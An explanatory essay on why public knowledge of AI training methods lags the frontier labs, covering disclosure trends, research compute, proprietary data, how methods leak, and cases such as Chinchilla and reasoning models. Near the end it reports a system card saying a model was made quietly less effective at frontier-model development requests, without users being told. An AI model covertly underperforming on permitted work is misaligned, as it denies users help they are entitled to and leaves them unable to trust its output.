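# Why public knowledge of AI training methods trails the leading labs, and how to allow for it when estimating what the labs can do

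## What does it mean for public training methods to lag the frontier?

Public training methods lag the frontier when the best recipe an outsider could assemble from published work at a given time is worse than the recipes the leading labs are using then. These labs, also called frontier labs, are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders learn how the training works from research papers, from models whose parameters anyone can download, and from what the companies choose to disclose. That record is incomplete, and much of it appears late.

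The lag is mostly a problem for people who have to judge from outside what the labs can do, such as forecasters, regulators and safety researchers. They can often estimate how many chips a lab has, and they can test the models it sells, but its training methods are harder to learn about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, names the lack of public information about how developers build their systems as the main gap in the evidence on AI development. Outsiders know least about systems that companies use only in-house. The report also acknowledges that companies sometimes need secrecy to protect their trade secrets, so public requests alone are unlikely to close the gap.

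### How a lab trains a model

A large language model is a neural network, which here means a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input text into an output. Training is the search for good parameter values. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers start with random parameters and improve them in stages.

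In pre-training, the first stage, staff gather text and other data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

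Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a reward. The reward can come from people's judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Labs have used this kind of training to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Teams alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied, so there is often no single day on which a model is finished.

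Developers can also use distillation, a cheap shortcut in which they train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation requires a stronger model, nobody can use it alone to advance the state of the art.

How much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training depends partly on how one looks at it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pre-training as the step that creates the abilities and the later techniques as ways of drawing them out, though he concedes that new algorithms can blur the line. OpenAI tracks pre-training by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data. Teaching a model to reason step by step drastically improves its abilities but does not improve its perplexity, so anyone following pre-training alone would miss those gains. A lab can therefore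 be ahead in either stage, and an outsider who knows one well may know very little about the other.

"Method" here means everything that affects the result apart from the amount of computing, including the design of the model, the training algorithms, the choice and cleaning of the data, and the tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, which is one operation on a pair of numbers. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations per second for a million seconds (about eleven and a half days), the training run uses 10^5 × 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^26 FLOP.

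It is harder to decide which compute to include in the total. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which puts duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, requires them to count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Analysts often cannot follow that rule because companies publish so little about the compute they use for post-training. Distillation is also ambiguous, since people usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model and leave out the compute used to train the stronger one. Two careful people can therefore give different figures for the same model and both be right by their own definitions.

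Training compute alone does not determine how capable a model is, because methods improve. An essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or data. Imagine a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. A developer who spends more moves up along the curve. A better method shifts the whole curve to the left, so that every level of capability costs less. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain: the compute the old method needed, divided by the compute the new one needs. Then

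effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

Suppose a lab finds a method that halves the compute needed. The efficiency gain is 2, and a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method is worth 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone still using the old method would have to spend 2 × 10^26 FLOP to get an equally capable model. If the lab then finds an unrelated method that cuts the requirement by a third, that is a further gain of 1.5, and the same run is worth 3 × 10^26. (This assumes the two savings don't overlap. Often they will, to some degree.)

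Effective compute is relative to a baseline. The run above has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP measured against the old method, but 10^26 measured against the lab's own current recipe. The useful baseline for comparing a lab with the public is the best published recipe, and the efficiency gain is then the lab's advantage from methods it hasn't published.

As the Epoch AI essay points out, the formula simplifies by treating the old and new curves as parallel. Some methods help more in larger runs. A method might save almost nothing at 10^23 FLOP and halve the compute needed at 10^26, so its efficiency gain has to be given for a particular scale. Distillation doesn't fit the formula either, because it reduces the compute needed to match existing models without making better ones possible. If the largest model anyone has trained took 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets a developer build a nearly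 equal model with much less, which looks like a huge efficiency gain. But a developer who uses the full 10^25 FLOP for distillation does not get a better model than the one it copies. Published estimates of the yearly rate of software progress differ widely, and they all depend on thin public data.

### Three gaps that people run together

When someone remarks that the public is "six months behind the labs", they could mean any of three things.

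The **method lead** is the time by which a lab's private training methods are ahead of published ones. For a single method, it runs from when the lab has the method working to when outsiders could use it too. The end point can be hard to fix because a method tends to become public in pieces. People first learn that something works, then roughly how, and the details that make it work well may come much later or never. For example, developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, commonly keep their data mixes secret. Outsiders usually can't identify the starting point until someone inside the lab describes it. For example, Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's researchers had their first convincing results on training reasoning models in mid-2023.

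The **release delay** is the time between a model existing inside a lab and the public being able to use it. Access can widen in steps, and AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* separates internal deployment, where a company's own staff use the model, from limited external deployment to selected partners and from full public deployment. Only full public deployment ends the release delay. The starting point is a matter of convention. Buck's post for the safety organisation Redwood Research, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, counts the delay for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, from the end of pre-training. AI Futures Notes counts the delay for Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the first internal deployment. The two starting points differ by the time that post-training and early testing take, which is enough to distort a comparison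 that ignores the difference.

Outsiders get little official information about a model while its release is delayed. California's law requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to third parties, so a company can use the model internally without publishing one. The largest developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

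The **open-model lag** is the time an open-weight model takes to match the capability of a closed one, which people can use only through the company that made it. Epoch AI computes it from a combined score over many benchmarks. For each day, its analysts take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the best model then out was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and they average it over all the days in the period. A stricter rule for what counts as a match gives a longer lag. The comparison covers only models that outsiders can test, and Epoch AI warns that labs do not always release their most capable models.

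The open-model lag can be longer or shorter than the method lead, and its size alone does not show which. People are tempted to use it in place of the method lead because, of the three, it is the only one that outsiders can easily measure on a routine basis. Buck does this to some extent, arguing that the labs can't have much "secret sauce" when open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data. The argument has some force, since developers who nearly keep up with fewer resources can't have hopeless methods. But Buck adds in a footnote that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which lets a developer copy what a method achieved without learning the method. If they did, the capability gap understates how far behind their algorithms are. Having less compute has the opposite effect, because a developer with the same methods as the labs but a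 tenth of the chips will still take longer to reach the same capability.

### One lab, three models

An invented lab shows how freely the gaps can vary. Call it Harrow, and suppose it builds three models, each with one new method.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow has the method working | January 2030 | January 2031 | February 2032 |
| The method becomes public | January 2032 | February 2031 | March 2032 |
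| Harrow finishes the model | June 2030 | March 2031 | June 2032 |
| The public can use the model | July 2030 | March 2032 | July 2032 |
| An open-weight model matches it | September 2030 | May 2032 | January 2034 |
| **Method lead** | **24 months** | 1 month | 1 month |
| **Release delay** | 1 month | **12 months** | 1 month |
| **Open-model lag** | 2 months | 2 months | **18 months** |

Harrow finds a way to halve the compute needed to pre-train model A and keeps it secret. It starts selling the model almost immediately. A rival with plenty of chips soon matches model A with an open-weight model, by using more compute with the old method and distilling from model A's answers. Harrow's method becomes public only when a university group rediscovers it two years later.

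Harrow publishes the method behind model B within weeks. But the model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, so Harrow restricts it to staff and a few partners for a year. By the time ordinary customers can use it, other developers have long been working with the same method and have nearly matched it.

Harrow publishes the method for model C and releases the model after a month of tests. But the training run was ten times larger than any open-weight developer can afford, and Harrow has become good at blocking distillation. So although the method is public, nobody else can afford to build model C for a year and a half.

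### Why each gap needs its own correction

Suppose an analyst wants to know in December 2031 what Harrow can do. The best Harrow model on sale is model A, and the analyst tests it thoroughly. The results are accurate for model A but out of date for Harrow, which has been running model B internally for nine months. The analyst can correct for the release delay by assuming that Harrow already has what the public will get in March 2032. Reading more papers on training would not remove the error, because it comes from the delay and the method behind model B has been public since February.

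The method lead matters when an estimate starts from hardware. Say that in early 2030 the analyst works out from Harrow's chips that model A will take 10^26 FLOP, and looks up what published recipes achieve at that scale. The forecast will be too low. The analyst can correct this by multiplying the compute by the efficiency gain and looking up the capability at 2 × 10^26 FLOP instead. If the analyst had started from model A's test scores, the same multiplication would count the secret method twice, because the scores already reflect it. The correction applies again to Harrow's next run, which also uses the method and which nobody can test yet.

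A method lead measured in months has to be converted into an efficiency gain before it can be used to estimate what a lab can do. If software progress multiplies efficiency by a factor g each year, a lead of L years makes a lab's methods about g^L times as efficient as public ones. With an invented g of 4, a half-year lead would make them 4^0.5 = 2 times as efficient. Any error in g leads to an error in this estimate.

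An analyst who starts from an open-weight model has to count back further. In May 2032 an open-weight model matches model B. Model B went on sale two months earlier (the open-model lag), and Harrow finished it twelve months before that (the release delay), so Harrow has had this capability for fourteen months. These two gaps add up because one follows the other. The method lead does not belong in that sum. Harrow kept the method behind model A secret for 24 months, yet an open-weight model matched model A three months after Harrow finished it.

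The gaps also affect one another. According to AI Futures Notes, one drawback of public deployment is that other developers can distil from the model and use it in their own research. A lab that holds a model back prevents both, so a long delay can leave open-weight developers further behind when the model comes out than they would have been after a prompt release.

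## Why do labs' methods run ahead of published ones?

The leading labs' methods are ahead of published ones because the labs learn things about training that outsiders would struggle to learn for themselves, and have fairly recently begun to keep much of this knowledge private.

### Labs publish less than they used to

In 2020 OpenAI published a research paper on GPT-3, its best language model at the time, reporting that the model had 175 billion parameters and could take in 2,048 tokens at once. Three years later OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use. It also says that OpenAI pre-trained the model on public and licensed data, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the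 hardware, the training compute, the way it built the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety.

Neither reason has a fixed end, since a method is worth keeping secret for as long as some rival lacks it, and the safety worry grows as models become more capable. OpenAI planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but that is far short of publishing. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, reviewed OpenAI's documents across those generations and found that the newer models have more real-world uses but come with less technical detail. Model pages, release notes and system cards, which deal mostly with safety testing, have largely replaced research papers.

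Google DeepMind went on publishing freely for longer. Then in April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had brought in stricter vetting of papers to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers described embargoes of up to six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management blocked other papers, including some with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. All of this rests on one newspaper's anonymous sources. If they are right, embargoes alone put DeepMind's methods up to six months ahead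 of the papers it releases, and the time it takes to write the papers adds to that lead.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The drop probably overstates the change, because the team had rewritten many of the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to gather the information itself for six companies. But OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored lower than the year before (by 14, 6, 5 and 29 points), and some companies stopped disclosing information they used to share. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but not in 2025.

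The system cards of 2026 contain very little about training. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has three short paragraphs. One is about how to compare test scores, and the other two mention diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, but not architecture, size or compute. Companies seem more willing to talk about their hardware. OpenAI announced that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI, at its site in Texas, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data. Google says that its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contains more than earlier cards did, but the additions it mentions are about the dataset, distribution and intended uses.

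The EU's AI Act now makes labs disclose a little more. In the form it requires, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave the size of its text data as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the largest range on offer. It named one public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. In the field for publicly known private datasets, it entered "N/A". The form has no field for the model's design or training algorithms.

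It is harder to tell how much of the missing research comes out late and how much never does. In the discussion under Lennart Finke's post *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke expected at least the successful results to surface after about six months. A commenter answered that frontier labs rarely share research that helps to improve frontier models. The post counts 233 papers on DeepMind's index since 2023, and a further comment was that this total includes a lot of science that has nothing to do with language models. These are only opinions from a comment thread, but the last is plausible, and it makes a count of papers a poor guide to what a lab is holding back. Writing papers also takes time, and *On closed-door AI safety research* lists that effort among the possible reasons why even safety work stays inside companies.

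### Most of the compute goes on finding out what works

Secrecy would matter less if outsiders could quickly rediscover what the labs know. The trouble is that finding out which training ideas work takes a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research compute went into the final runs that produced released models. For OpenAI they drew on an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai they used the spending that the companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They then estimated the price of each final run from its FLOP:

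cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours. They assumed that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of peak speed and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. The last row of the table is the first row minus the final runs.

| | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $216 million | $141 million |
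| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Left for everything else | $4.5 billion | $189 million | $109 million |

(The periods differ a little. OpenAI's figures are for 2024, and the other two run into 2025.)

"Everything else" includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Its share of spending overstates its share of computation, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting leave chips idle more during experiments than in a final run. The estimates are also very uncertain. The share MiniMax spent on final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12% if one leaves out those of its video models. But OpenAI could spend about 24 times as much as Z.ai on everything apart from final runs, a gap that a fourfold error would not close.

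So a rival who learned OpenAI's finished recipe could repeat the final run for perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute that year. The other nine tenths is roughly what it cost to find the recipe. Budgets have grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though that includes the compute for serving its users.

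Some evidence points the other way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Many of the innovations took little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. About half of the innovations would have been possible for a researcher limited to eight H100s (a common AI chip), or for one limited to the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

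The computation that innovations require is rising, though. Among those that needed more than a trivial amount, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while the computing power that a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3. If the trend holds, Barnett calculates, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. By Denain and Wu's formula, that is 1.1 million chip-hours if the chips reach a quarter of their peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $2.2 million and take 1,000 chips about 47 days. A well-funded university could manage that once in a while, whereas OpenAI's $4.5 billion from 2024 would pay for about 2,000 projects of that size.

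Barnett acknowledges that the count covers only experiments reported in successful papers, so it misses failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. It also leaves out post-training and anything closed labs kept to themselves. Meta and DeepSeek had already picked the 36 innovations from a much longer list of published ideas, and the total excludes most of the work of picking them. The figures therefore show that good ideas often take little compute to come up with, but finding out which ideas are good could still take a great deal. An outsider reading the literature in 2024 had access to almost all of the 36, along with hundreds of other ideas that don't work.

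### Small experiments can give the wrong answer

Researchers with small budgets struggle to pick the best methods because small experiments don't give reliable answers about scale-dependent methods, whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the Transformer as an example, since it saves more compute the larger the run is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method saves 3% of the compute at 10^22 FLOP and 50% at 10^26, and that two runs of the same recipe at the smaller scale typically differ by 5% through chance. A university group that tests the method at 10^22 FLOP can't tell the saving from noise, so it may not write up the result, or may report that the method doesn't help. A lab that tests the method at several sizes sees the saving grow and keeps working on it, so it can get ahead even if both groups had the idea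 at the same time.

Conversely, some tricks help small models but stop helping larger ones, and an academic group has little chance of noticing. The published literature therefore contains too many of these tricks and too few methods that help only in large runs, and a reader can't tell which are which without doing the large runs. Epoch AI cites the need to test whether algorithms scale well as one reason labs' experiments take so much compute.

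Other methods need many chips at once but very few operations in total. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody has to train a whole model to show that they work. But developing ZeRO, a technique for splitting a model's training across many chips, took hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second, or about 50 H100s. Researchers without such a cluster can't test methods like this and have little reason to invent them.

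Epoch AI points out that having little compute pushes developers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. DeepSeek is the usual example of such a developer. A lab planning an enormous training run may prefer a recipe it trusts. But Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to find new methods faster overall, partly because most notable past innovations, such as reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of it.

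### Labs buy and build data that nobody else has

Anyone can download much of the raw material for pre-training, such as Common Crawl. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks for the model to attempt and a way to score the attempts. Developers call the software that supplies these an environment. It might be a copy of a shopping website where the model has to place an order, or a program with a bug and some tests that the repaired version must pass.

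*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 companies that make environments for the labs. Most keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. A copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, 300 copies would cost $6 million, which is a small sum for OpenAI but more than most university groups will ever have. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals write the tasks and scoring rules. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new firm's first customer, while OpenAI spends more in total with fewer suppliers and is building its own team.

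Several of these details are Kourabi and Patel's own estimates, but OpenAI's EU summary supports the general picture. In it, OpenAI says that it and its vendors create training data, and that experienced professionals helped make examples of real office work. Even a lab's requests for data can be sensitive. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, a data contractor with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, several other labs largely stopped buying from Scale. Kourabi and Patel explain that the labs didn't want Meta to see which data they requested most.

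The public has substitutes, at least for coding. SWE-rebench, an open collection of programming tasks, contains 21,336 usable tasks filtered automatically from 450,000 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. The company Prime Intellect runs a hub for open environments. But the public can't easily get private code, and Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups for their code archives.

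Labs also have two kinds of data that outsiders lack. The first is the record of how people use their products. OpenAI says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. The second is text written by the lab's own models. OpenAI generated synthetic data for Astra with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and it also uses specialised internal models for this purpose. An outsider who knew exactly how Astra was trained would still lack those models.

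Data stays private more easily than algorithms do. A researcher can explain a training rule in conversation, and the listener can try it the next day. A listener who learns that ten thousand tested environments help still has to build them.

### How methods get out

Even so, a lot gets out. Epoch AI says knowledge spreads through gossip among researchers, moves between companies, and reconstruction from public information. It also describes a "four minute mile" effect, named for how other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes after the first one did. When one lab shows that something is possible, the others put real effort into it without having to worry that it is a dead end.

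Researchers who change companies probably spread the most knowledge, because they take with them a sense of which settings matter and which attempts failed, and most of that never appears in a paper. As evidence that other groups can reconstruct a method, Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies had reasoning models within months.

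Papers from open-weight developers are the richest public source on training methods. Barnett studied Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training in such detail. Barnett lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five and twelve came from elsewhere. The share from elsewhere may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. But a company can release a model for anyone to download and still disclose little about how it trained the model. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba an average transparency score of only 30 out of 100.

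Suppliers may also spread know-how from the labs to their competitors. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge, one of the firms that recruit experts for the labs, also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments played a huge part in improving those companies' models. If so, some of the know-how reaches competitors without any researcher leaking it.

A developer that learned a method through a leak on the day of a model's release would still have to train a new model, which Epoch AI puts at around three months, and the lab would keep making progress in the meantime. The spending figures give a rough test of how much copying saves. A company that can copy what works should need fewer experiments, and so should use a larger share of its compute for final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, does not. Denain and Wu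 draw no firm conclusion because the figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

Some labs are also trying to slow the spread of their methods. In the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had made Claude less effective at requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pre-training pipelines, and that users would not see when this happened. If such restrictions last, they could increasingly hold outsiders back as more of the research comes to depend on AI help, since a lab can use its own models without the restrictions.

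### Copying runs both ways

Epoch AI argues that knowledge leaking out of the labs need not bring everyone level, because the labs also copy from others. Lab staff read the academic literature and can study open-weight models in as much detail as anyone. DeepSeek, for example, published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a way to shrink the KV cache, the stored data about earlier tokens that a model rereads each time it produces a new one. Any closed lab can use both methods, and would have little reason to announce that it had.

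Researchers also move both into and out of the leading labs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French developer, but many others go from universities and smaller companies to the labs, which can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Pay at the two US labs is still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

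An analyst should therefore treat the best public recipe as the least that a lab has available, though only roughly, because a lab may judge that switching to a published method isn't worth the trouble. Publishing a method shrinks the method lead if the labs already had it in private. If it was new to them as well, they can add it to what they have, and the gap stays about the same.

The lead can also last even if every secret leaks. Say a lab finds 12 useful improvements a year that outsiders don't have, and each takes six months to become public. Then about 12 × 0.5 = 6 of them are private at any time, though which six changes every half-year. If leaks speed up so that each secret lasts only three months, the number falls to three. If the lab then doubles its rate of discovery, the number returns to six.

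## Which secret methods later became public, and how long did that take?

How far a lab stays ahead depends on how long its methods stay secret, and a few cases are documented well enough to measure this. In the best-documented ones, a lab had a method for between six months and a year and a half before outsiders could use it.

The table covers four cases: the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text; GPT-4; the training of reasoning models; and, for comparison, DeepMind's protein system AlphaFold 2.

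| | First sign inside a lab | Public disclosure | First open reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | Probably by autumn 2021, at OpenAI | March 2022, in a DeepMind paper | Usable at once; outsiders checked the analysis in April 2024 |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training finished | March 2023, without the recipe | None of the recipe; an open-weight model matched the later GPT-4o in December 2024 |
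| Reasoning models | Mid-2023, at OpenAI | September 2024, with o1 | January 2025, with DeepSeek-R1 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Unknown | Results in late 2020, full method in July 2021 | July 2021, nearly as good |

The dates in the first column are the least certain, because outsiders have had to piece them together from leaks, hints and later recollections.

### The Chinchilla rule

A lab that has fixed its pre-training budget can spend it on a large model and a modest amount of text, or on a smaller model and more text. The compute is roughly

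C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model half the size can therefore train on twice the text for the same money.

In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule that favoured larger models over more training data. A developer with ten times the compute was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Other developers followed this advice, so models kept growing while most still trained on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had only 0.5.

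Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and data should grow in step, so that a developer with four times the compute doubles both. Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², or

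N = √(C ÷ 120).

DeepMind had used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. For that much compute, the rule gives about 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The team trained a model with those numbers, called Chinchilla, and it clearly beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests.

The 2020 rule was wrong because of how the earlier researchers handled the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually shrink it during training. As Hoffmann and colleagues explain, the earlier researchers planned every run for the same length and used measurements from partway through as the results of shorter runs, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, which distorted the trend from small budgets to large ones. Most of the earlier models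 were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters.

One can estimate what the rule was worth in effective compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from its published plots and fitted this formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658.

The first term is the error that no model can remove. The other two shrink as the model and the dataset grow. For Gopher's size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 2.00. A model with 46 billion parameters and 910 billion tokens would have the same loss. By the 6ND formula, training it would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, against 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, so the efficiency gain is about 2. The same calculation gives a gain of about 3 for Megatron-Turing NLG, because following the old advice further wasted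 more compute. These figures are rough, since none of the models used to fit the loss formula had much more than 16 billion parameters.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found a mistake in one of DeepMind's three estimates of the best balance. That estimate fitted the data poorly and had implausibly narrow error bars. The corrected version agreed with the other two and with the figure of 20.

According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the scaling laws before DeepMind published them, though Buck gives no date. OpenAI may have known by autumn 2021, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at an online meetup. The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4* reports, from an attendee's summary, that Altman expected GPT-4 to be little larger than GPT-3 but to need far more compute. Under OpenAI's published rule, a model with ten times GPT-3's compute would have had about 960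 billion parameters, so the company seems to have dropped the rule by then. If so, it was at least six months ahead of the public.

The hint is not conclusive. Altman attributed the expected progress to better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, and a lab might also avoid a very large model because it is expensive to run. The summary was unofficial, and its writer took it down at Altman's request. Few outsiders could have worked out the rule from it. *Is the scaling race finally on*, a post written a week after the DeepMind paper, argued that OpenAI had very likely noticed the problem, but its writer could make sense of OpenAI's choices only after reading the paper. The post added that quite a few competitors had by then spent part of their compute on models that were too large and trained too little.

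The public rule of 20 training tokens per parameter soon stopped being the best recipe. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but that a company also has to pay to run the model for its users. Many developers now train a smaller model on far more text. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 250 per parameter. An analyst who applies the rule of 20 to a model built for heavy use will probably overestimate its number of parameters.

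### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI kept GPT-4 to itself for 218 days after training ended, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It released the model in March 2023, so training must have ended in early August 2022.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the middle of that period, in November 2022, with a weaker model, so most people formed their first impression of modern chatbots when a much better model already existed. Buck writes that it would have been useful to know then that GPT-4 was more intelligent than one might have expected. Tech Monitor quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had already had ChatGPT's own model for about ten months and had assumed that someone else would build a similar chatbot. Hardly any of what went into ChatGPT was secret, because GPT-3 had been available to developers for more than two years. Other companies had similar pieces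 but had not combined them.

GPT-4's release made the model public, but its technical report left out the details of how it was trained, so open-weight developers had to work out their own methods to match it. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, no open-weight model reached the level of GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor, until DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

Delays like GPT-4's may have become rarer. Buck thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing, and that OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. Cloutier and colleagues estimate 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, but they had to assume that training finished in mid-February 2026. Buck warns that the trend could reverse if one company pulls far enough ahead to feel less pressure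 from its rivals.

### Reasoning models

The techniques behind reasoning models were public before OpenAI combined them. As Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* recounts, Google researchers showed in January 2022 that language models give better answers when prompted to work step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI had also published two papers on maths problems. In one, a model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. In the other, from May 2023, OpenAI trained a verifier to check each step, using 800,000 steps that it had hired people to judge.

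The secret was that large-scale reinforcement learning could teach a model to write long chains of thought, spot its own mistakes and start again, and that the model kept improving with more training. Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*, based on interviews with the researchers, describes a breakthrough that year which OpenAI first called Q* and later Strawberry. OpenAI was the first to combine these techniques, all of which already existed.

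Part of the secret leaked in November 2023. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two anonymous sources who said that staff had written to the board about a dangerous discovery shortly before it dismissed Altman. One of them said that Q* could solve maths problems at grade-school level, and that this success had made researchers very optimistic about it. Reuters could not verify the claims. The day before his dismissal, Altman had said he was in the room for a major advance "in the last couple weeks". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, thought he might have meant Q*. Dating the method from Altman's remark would put its start several months too late.

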